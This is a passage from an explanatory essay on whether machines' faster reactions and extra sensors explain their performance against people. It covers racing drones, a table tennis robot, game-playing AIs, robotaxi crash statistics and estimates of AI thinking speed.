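Swift gained the rest by accelerating harder and taking tighter turns. In the split S, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to optimise its path over a longer stretch of track than human pilots, who plan no more than one gate ahead. They also think the inertial sensor let Swift turn without keeping the next gate in view. Swift's short delay probably helped in the turns too, because a drone that corrects its errors sooner can fly closer to a gate. The race data can't show how much each factor contributed.

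Swift was simply slower in only two of its ten losses. Four others followed a collision with the opponent, and four followed a collision with a gate. Swift had no information about where its opponent was, so it flew just as hard when it was ahead. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to reduce the risk of crashing.

### The Abu Dhabi races

Autonomous drones have improved quickly. Fortune (2019) reported that the winning drone in a contest in Austin, Texas, took 11 seconds to fly a course that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew in six. MAVLab, the group at Delft University of Technology that built that drone, entered another in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

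This was a harder test than Swift's because the researchers did not control the conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues had collected their training data with an external motion-tracking system, which the Abu Dhabi organisers prohibited. The organisers also supplied the drones. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), a paper by another entrant, reports that the organisers deliberately limited the sensors to one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor.

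MAVLab's drone beat three champion pilots in a row, the first time an autonomous drone had won an independently organised contest against people. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone completed two laps of the 11-gate track in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The best human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds. However, those results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots in the races they lost to the drone, or for the drone in the final. The drone was clearly faster than the pilots who finished other races, but its wins did not come from three complete, timed races.

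Two of the other autonomous entrants lost races to human pilots without recording a time, even though they flew the same model of drone as MAVLab, with the same sensors. Their electronics presumably also responded faster than a person, so the difference between MAVLab and the rest came mainly from software and training.

Bahnam and colleagues emphasise that their neural network sent commands directly to the drone's motors 500 times a second. The delay between an event and the drone's response is longer than the 2 milliseconds between commands. The camera took only 90 pictures a second, and the team's simulations assumed that each one reached the system 17 milliseconds late. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone would move nearly half a metre in that time.

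The software compensated for the delay by using the inertial readings to calculate how far the drone had moved since each picture. In simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10. Prediction can cancel much of the effect of a delay if the delay is known and the motion is predictable, for a machine as well as for a person.

The team also had to trade speed against reliability. A cautious network that took about 23 seconds succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights. The network that won the separate time trial for autonomous drones took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven flights. Both crashes happened because the drone turned so violently that it exceeded the range of its accelerometer. In a race between four autonomous drones, MAVLab's drone flew into a slower competitor because it could not detect other aircraft.

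A human won the next edition, in January 2026, when MinChan Kim of South Korea beat the drone of the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body, by five races to four. The drone had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. According to the institute's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim often let the drone lead early on, then flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover, the same weakness that Kaufmann and colleagues had reported in Swift.

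### Ace at the table

A drone can learn a fixed track in advance, but a table tennis robot has to respond to shots that an opponent tries to make unpredictable. The robot Ace uses nine ordinary cameras around the court to locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Three other units, each combining an event camera with moving mirrors and a zoom lens, follow the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin, which affects how the ball curves and bounces.

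According to the Nature paper, the 20.2-millisecond delay consists mainly of 10.2 milliseconds to locate the ball, about 5 to compute a movement, and a lag of up to 5 before the arm follows its commands. But the neural network that controls the arm issues a new command only every 32 milliseconds, so a change just after one command can't affect the arm's movement until the next. The response time should therefore range from about 20 to 52 milliseconds. In one rally the ball clipped the net, and Dürr and colleagues found that the robot's movement began to change 49 milliseconds later. That is more than twice the advertised figure, but less than a quarter of the human figure.

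In April 2025, Ace played five elite amateurs, who had trained for more than ten years, and two professionals from the Japanese league. None had faced it before. Two licensed umpires officiated under almost unchanged international rules. Ace beat three of the five amateurs, winning seven of 13 games. It lost to both professionals, winning one of seven games.

Ace won points by returning the ball consistently. The human players' winning shots had more speed and spin than usual, but Ace's were no faster than its other shots. Its fastest shot reached 16.4 metres per second, and it returned human shots of up to 19.6. Rallies lasted 5.0 shots on average, compared with 3.9 in typical matches between people.

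Ace's short delay probably contributed to this consistency. It hit the ball sooner after the bounce than the players did, which also gave them less time to respond. But its advantage did not grow with the speed of the ball, as it should have if latency were the main limit. Ace returned shots of up to 14 metres per second at least as often as people did, but above 16 metres per second both return rates dropped. Prediction errors may partly explain Ace's drop. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Sony AI that the team's physics model had overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so it predicted the ball would drop sooner than it did.

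### Ace against better players

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports further matches against eight professionals. According to the text, licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but a note to the results describes five of the nine sessions as internal assessments with no external umpires.

| Opponent and date in 2026 | Best world ranking | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
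|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao, 17 February | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| Shiomi, 26 February | 32 (women) | No | 75% |
| Ono, 4 March | 296 (men) | No | 0% |
| Shiomi, 18 March | 32 (women) | No | 100% |
| Okano, 18 March | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| Kihara, 25 March | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki, 25 March | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi, 25 March | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano, 21 April | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |

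The sessions with external umpires only partly support Sony AI's conclusion that Ace can consistently outperform professionals. They support it for the two women, including Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, but Ace won half of its matches or fewer against the two men. Sony AI also organised the matches and published the results itself, without the peer review that the 2025 matches received.

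Ace improved a great deal within a year, but its reaction time hardly changed. The delay in detecting the ball fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, and a ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves only 3 centimetres in 1.5 milliseconds. The team made larger changes elsewhere. They roughly doubled the size of the control network, trained it on shots from stronger players, improved the serves, and fitted more powerful motors to a lighter arm. The shorter delay therefore explains little of the improvement, although Ace might not have reached this level with a much longer one.

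The team had to teach Ace to anticipate. As the practice shots became harder, the robot had less time to respond, so the team added a reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. Even a machine that responds in 20 milliseconds needs much longer to move its arm into position. Ace anticipates by predicting the ball's flight after the opponent has hit it, whereas a person can also read the opponent's body before the hit.

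Human opponents may find Ace's shots harder to anticipate than another person's. Hirano said that the robot moved into position, stopped and then hit, which made the ball's direction hard to predict, and that she could not exploit its emotions as she would a person's. Players might overcome some of this with practice, but Shiomi, the only player who returned, won a quarter of her matches at first and none three weeks later. One player is too few to draw a conclusion from, and the robot may have changed in between.

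### Why game-playing systems had speed limits

A program playing a video game doesn't have to move an arm or overcome air resistance. In principle, it could act on every frame with perfect accuracy and win through speed without playing especially well. For this reason, developers have often slowed their systems down when testing them against people.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build bases and command armies in real time. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed because the game was designed for players with human limits, and removing those limits would change the nature of the game. Vice reported that AlphaStar could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and that DeepMind added a 110-millisecond delay between seeing a frame and acting on it. AlphaStar also had to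 move a camera to see different parts of the map, as people do. DeepMind (2019) set these limits with the help of a professional player, Dario Wünsch.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. The game runs at 30 steps a second, but OpenAI let the system act only on every fourth step, to bring it closer to human speed. OpenAI also let the game continue while the system computed each action, which added delay but made better use of the computers. The resulting reaction time was 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests.

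Matching averages in this way does not make a contest equal. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) cites the researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that OpenAI's agents, even with a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, interrupted spells in ways that seemed impossible for people. People also take longer to react during a game than laboratory figures suggest, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged.

Action counts are also misleading. Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out that people waste many of their clicks repeating the same command, so a program with fewer actions per minute may still get more done. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that a fair comparison must also account for how accurate each click was and whether the player made it during combat.

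### Separating speed from other advantages

The most direct way to measure how much a machine's speed helps is to add a delay and see how much worse it performs. Researchers have done this in several games, with very different results.

| Game | Added or measured delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super Smash Bros. | 33 to 67 ms | Fairly strong play |
| Super Smash Bros. | 100 to 167 ms | Sharp fall in performance |
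| Capture the flag | Up to 375 ms | No effect on the chance of winning |
| Capture the flag | 448 ms | Win rate fell to 85% |

The first two rows come from *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and the other two from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). The 2017 results may exaggerate the effect of delay, because the researchers failed to train a competitive network with a memory, which would have helped the system predict what happened during the delay. The effect of delay varies similarly for people. According to *Am I Playing Better Now?* (2025), studies have found that added delay starts to affect players at anywhere from 23 to 500 milliseconds, with smaller delays affecting faster games.

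Training can matter a great deal even when the reaction delay is the same. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three versions of a system for the game Blade & Soul, all with an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match professional players. Against professionals, the aggressive version won 11 of 12 games, the balanced one 5 of 12, and the defensive one 5 of 10.

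Nobody has published an equivalent test of Ace or the racing drones against people. For Ace, researchers could build one version with a delay of 230 milliseconds, another with two cameras at head height instead of the twelve around the court, and a third whose arm accelerates no faster than a human player's. They would need to retrain each version, because a network trained with a short delay would fail with a long one even if a different strategy would work. They should also test the changes together, because precise spin measurements might make up for a longer delay by improving the robot's predictions.

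The slower version would need some way to see its opponent. People can return fast shots despite a delay of 230 milliseconds partly because they watch the other player's body, but Ace's control network receives only the state of the ball and the robot. If Ace were slowed down without a view of the opponent, it would lack the information that people use to compensate for their delay, and the test would overstate the value of speed.

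Return rates would be a better way to compare the versions than match results, because every shot counts as a trial and so provides far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in Ace's win rate from 75% to 50%, researchers would need about 58 matches with each version, and Ace played only seven in April 2025. If latency is what matters, the slower version should return slow balls about as well as the original and do increasingly worse as the ball gets faster. If it did as well as the original at every speed, Ace's performance would have to come from its sensors, arm or training.

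## Do extra sensors and constant attention make driving safer?

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the largest field test so far of extra sensors combined with constant attention. Sony AI chose the opponents for its table tennis robot, but a robotaxi has to deal with whoever is on the road. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the most public data of any operator. Its cars combine lidar, radar and cameras, according to TechSpot, and they watch every direction at once without getting tired or distracted.

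If these cars crash less often than people do, the reason could be their sensors, quick responses or constant attention. It could also be that they drive slowly and obey the rules, which people can do too.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety page compares the number of crashes on those miles with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

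| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes (Waymo against benchmark) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to people inside or outside the Waymo car. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap between 3 and 58. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

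The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end injury crashes, it predicts 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%. Even a car that detects everything around it can't do much about a driver behind who fails to brake, and rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

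Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the places it serves. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the road types being compared, which exclude freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of one crash per 100 miles. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

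Waymo also adjusts for location. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, and a taxi service spends much of its time in them, so Waymo weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there.

The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas robotaxi companies have to report all of theirs. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those results don't depend on it.

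The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. It also covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo includes them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it can't show whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober person who is paying attention.

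### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies had to send to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. These included many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers read the description of each robotaxi incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

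They began with 1,692 records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads, involved a human driver or lacked a usable description, which left 736. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of these, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

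Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. Waymo compares 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars with 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues compare 0.28 with 1.49. Their rates are lower because they left out Waymo crashes that they thought a person wouldn't have reported to the police, and didn't raise the human rate to account for unreported crashes. The similar reductions are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how Waymo handles unreported crashes.

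The results for single cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, while the figure calculated from the rates in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 76%. The studies differ mainly in their estimates of the human rate, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo gave most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. When IIHS counted all reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate.

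In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the 40% reduction could be due to chance. Hitting the car in front is a typical mistake for an inattentive driver, so we would expect this contrast if constant attention explained much of why Waymo's cars crash less. However, leaving a bigger gap would have a similar effect, and the 91% figure is based on only two crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate.

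The study provides less evidence about the extra sensors. About 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which TechSpot calls unexpected for a car whose sensors don't all depend on visible light. But nobody has published Waymo's mileage by time of day. If its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than private cars do, a larger share of their crashes would happen then, even if they were very safe in the dark.

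### Where the crash figures stop

Both studies depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily. No federal rule requires robotaxi companies to publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. The IIHS study is also a preprint, and Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. The study is still more independent than Waymo's page, because its authors chose the method and decided which crashes counted.

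The cars face a limited range of conditions. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, notes that they travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars can also contact a remote employee for help in a confusing situation, so their record reflects some human support.

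Empty cars make the injury figures look slightly better. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo car, so nobody in it could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

There is too little evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category and says it hasn't driven far enough to report them separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If its cars were twice as safe, the expected number would be three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

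In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the reporting system isn't good enough to track a large expansion. That seems a fair summary of the evidence for Waymo, but it doesn't extend to robotaxis in general.

### A driver whose eyes are always on the conflict

To see how much attention matters compared with quick responses, consider how far a car travels before it stops. At speed v, with a delay of t before the brakes are applied and a deceleration of a, the distance is

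d = vt + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Braking takes about 29 metres. A machine that responds in 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres, for a total of 35. An attentive driver who takes one second to respond needs 49 metres, and a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds before that one-second response needs 89.

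If an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the machine stops in time, the attentive driver hits it at about 11 metres per second, and the driver with the phone hits it at full speed. At 60 metres, the attentive driver also stops, but the driver with the phone still doesn't brake before hitting the obstacle. In this example, paying attention shortens a driver's stopping distance by 40 metres, and the machine's quicker response shortens it by another 14.

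Waymo's researchers have tried to make this comparison with real crashes. They modeled a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone acts, such as another car pulling out across your lane. The model responds and takes evasive action like a sober person who was looking at the danger when it arose.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes from ten years in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They chose crashes in which one road user had to respond to another's sudden action, except those in which the responding car was hit from behind. They replaced the responding driver with Waymo's system in a simulation, and a conflict still arose in 16 cases. They then simulated the same 16 conflicts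 with the attentive model, which copied Waymo's behaviour until the conflict began.

Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and the attentive model prevented 10. The model made another five less severe and did not improve the outcome of one. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

On these figures, a driver with human reactions who always watched the danger would get about nine-tenths of Waymo's benefit. The other nine percentage points would have to come from everything else the machine does better once a conflict has begun, including sensing, responding and choosing between braking and steering. Those points still matter because they cut the remaining risk by more than half, from 16% to 7%. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much of that comes from the sensors and how much from faster responses.

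The model also attributes to attention some of the benefit that arguably comes from the sensors. A careful driver at a junction looks left, then right, then in the mirror, and can miss something in one direction while looking in another. A person would need to know in advance where every conflict would come from to have their eyes on each one, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. Waymo's cars come close to this ideal partly because their sensors cover all directions at once. A real attentive person can't do that, and would probably do worse than the model.

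The sample is far too small for precise conclusions. Waymo's system had only two fewer collisions than the model. If the two were equally good and their results differed in only two conflicts, Waymo would do better in both a quarter of the time. All 16 cases come from one suburb, and Waymo's own staff ran the simulations. The paper's abstract also states that Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury compared with the model in every event. This can't be literally true, because Waymo's system avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and the model avoided 10, so both avoided the crash completely in at least six conflicts, leaving no injury risk to reduce.

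The model can't measure the benefit of staying out of conflicts altogether, because it copies what Waymo's system did before each conflict. That benefit may matter more than either senses or speed. Waymo's safety page describes earlier simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler. Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Avoiding most of the first group presumably required only a driver who didn't speed or run red lights, which a person can do with ordinary eyesight.

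### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Unlike Waymo, Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 in favour of cameras alone. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made for driving without radar. The first is that Tesla's cameras became so good that radar added more noise than information. This is possible, since radar can report objects that aren't there or fail to separate a stopped car from the bridge above it. Engineers must then decide which sensor to trust when the two disagree. But a bad result from combining two sensors may mean only that the software gave the worse one too much weight. The argument also concerns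 average conditions, while the main reason to carry radar is to have a backup when the cameras fail.

Musk's second argument is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. This is a reasonable argument that cameras can match people, at least if they see as well as human eyes do, but it isn't a reason to settle for matching them. People also crash in fog and low sun, and cautious drivers slow down because they know they can't see.

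Jalopnik replies that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is right about radar, but lidar loses range in fog and dust, as cameras do, though it works better than they do in the dark.

NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility since October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused injury.

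NHTSA is concerned that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' visibility is poor. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, but its analysis indicated that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led Tesla to report too few crashes.

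Tesla has said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the glare problem. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA said it didn't know when Tesla had released its update or which cars had it, and listed six more incidents to examine.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for far more detail, including the range and accuracy of each sensor in fog, smoke and direct sunlight (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for all material connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title by itself is weak evidence against Tesla, because the document could be anything from a test report to one engineer's proposal.

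Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September for one of them. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and there had been no recall over poor visibility. Tesla has continued to improve its camera-based software. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports the company's claim, made in November, that the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. That figure doesn't separate fog or glare from other situations.

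The investigation could end in a recall without settling the argument about sensors. A camera-only car could be acceptably safe if it recognised glare early, slowed down and alerted the driver in good time. But the driver is a poor backup in low sun and fog, which affect human eyes as well as cameras. Radar would be more likely to keep working when both fail.

Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates wouldn't show whether extra sensors make driving safer either. Most of Tesla's miles have a supervising driver, who prevents some crashes and perhaps causes others. By July 2026 its cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have about 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance and Waymo about 0.5, so even a record with no crashes could be due to chance. The companies also differ in their maps, software and choice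 of roads.

A better test would be to run the same company's software with and without radar or lidar, retraining it each time, and compare how often it failed to detect something. Tesla may already have part of the answer. NHTSA has asked the company for its tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between versions.

### What the Tempe crash adds

A car with lidar, radar and cameras can still hit someone it has detected. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with all three struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to supervise it.

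The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at roughly 19 metres per second, so it was then more than 100 metres away. With a one-second delay and the same firm braking, the formula above gives a stopping distance of about 45 metres.

The software detected her but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go next, so it kept losing the most useful information, which was that something was moving steadily across the road towards the car's path.

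The software determined that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, because the system raised so many false alarms that braking for all of them would have been dangerous. That pause used up nearly all the remaining time. The supervising employee had been looking at a phone and took hold of the steering wheel too late.

Sharper or longer-range sensors would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the system already had several seconds of readings that it couldn't interpret. A faster computer wouldn't have helped much either, because the final delay was deliberate. Uber added it because the software was not good enough at telling real hazards from false ones.

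Teoh and colleagues name this crash as one of two that were each enough to shut down a company's robotaxi programme. In the other, in 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Waymo's cars use the same three kinds of sensor as Uber's did, yet Waymo reports 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 its benchmark predicts. Waymo's sensors are newer, but much of that difference must come from how well the software interprets what they detect.

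## How much faster do AI systems think than people?

A robotaxi or a racing drone can't move faster than its motor and surroundings allow, however quickly its computer works. Faster thinking should help more with programming, research and office work, most of which happens on a screen. Estimates of the machines' speed advantage vary enormously. Electronic parts switch about ten million times as fast as brain cells fire, but when researchers timed AI agents and people on the same tasks, the agents were less than nine times as fast.

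### The argument from components

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known version of the argument that machines could think faster than people, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor performs about 2 billion steps a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while electronic processors can communicate at the speed of light. The brain compensates by using nearly 100 billion neurons at once. But Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in sequence, because each step has to wait for the one before.

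Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a person does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, a one-minute wait would feel like a week.

The summary contrasts this with a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. This example assumes that web pages load ten times as fast too. If loading pages takes 20 seconds of a one-minute search and doesn't speed up, thinking ten times as fast only cuts the search to 24 seconds.

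### How many steps replace one neural event?

One step of a processor does much less than one firing of a neuron. If a machine needs k steps in sequence to do the work of one firing, its advantage in thinking speed is

S = (processor steps per second / neural firings per second) / k

With Bostrom's figures, S is 10 million when k is 1 and 10,000 when k is 1,000. The machine would lose its speed advantage only if k reached 10 million. Steps that run in parallel don't count towards k because they add no delay, though they do need more hardware.

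*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses k = 1,000, which it considers generous to the brain. It acknowledges that scientists disagree about how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire, but argues that the longest chain of dependent steps is unlikely to be much more than a thousand because biological computation is mostly parallel.

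Distance also adds to k. A machine with as many parts as a brain would probably fill many chips. Light takes 33 nanoseconds to cross a ten-metre room, enough time for 67 processor steps. That is well within an allowance of 1,000, but signals take more steps to cross larger machines. Bostrom calculates that a brain with a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds could be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet. That system would have far more capacity, but it would be no faster than the 60-centimetre brain on tasks that required all its parts to exchange results at each step.

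The component argument is therefore fairly good evidence that physics allows minds much faster than ours. But we can infer little from it about existing AI systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind circuits wired specifically to do the work of neurons. Today's models instead run on chips that share their arithmetic units among billions of stored numbers and spend much of their time fetching those numbers from memory.

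### What a language model does for each word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. To choose a token, the model passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's results. The model can't start on the next token until it has chosen the current one, so a long answer requires many steps that must run one after another.

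Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 100 tokens a second. Each token takes 10 milliseconds. In that time, a 2-gigahertz processor can take 20 million steps and Bostrom's fastest neuron can fire twice, so the processor is 10 million times faster than the neuron. But the model gets through only 10,000 layers a second, compared with the hundred or so sequential steps that Bostrom allows the brain. On this rough count, the model has about a hundred times the brain's serial speed, which is 100,000 times smaller than the processor's advantage over the neuron.

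Much of the time a language model takes to produce a token is spent moving data. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each takes up one byte, the chip must move 100 gigabytes each time. Memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second can do this at most 80 times a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Splitting the model across eight chips raises the limit to 640 times a second, though the time the chips spend exchanging results lowers it somewhat.

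Companies usually process many users' requests in one batch, because the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. A large batch increases throughput but makes each user wait longer. A company can offer a faster mode by using smaller batches or more chips, but each token costs more. It can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. This turns some of the serial work into parallel work, though it helps less when the text is hard to predict.

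### Ten bits per second

Human thinking speed is hard to measure because nobody can count a person's thoughts. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister instead estimated how much information people use when they act. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In Twenty Questions, a good guesser can pick out one of about a million things (2²⁰) with 20 such questions, so the other player's choice contains about 20 bits. That player thinks of the thing in a few seconds, which suggests a thinking speed of 10 bits per second or less.

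Typing gives a similar figure. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, this makes ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. The rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

This leaves out how hard the typist presses each key, because the force makes no difference to the text.

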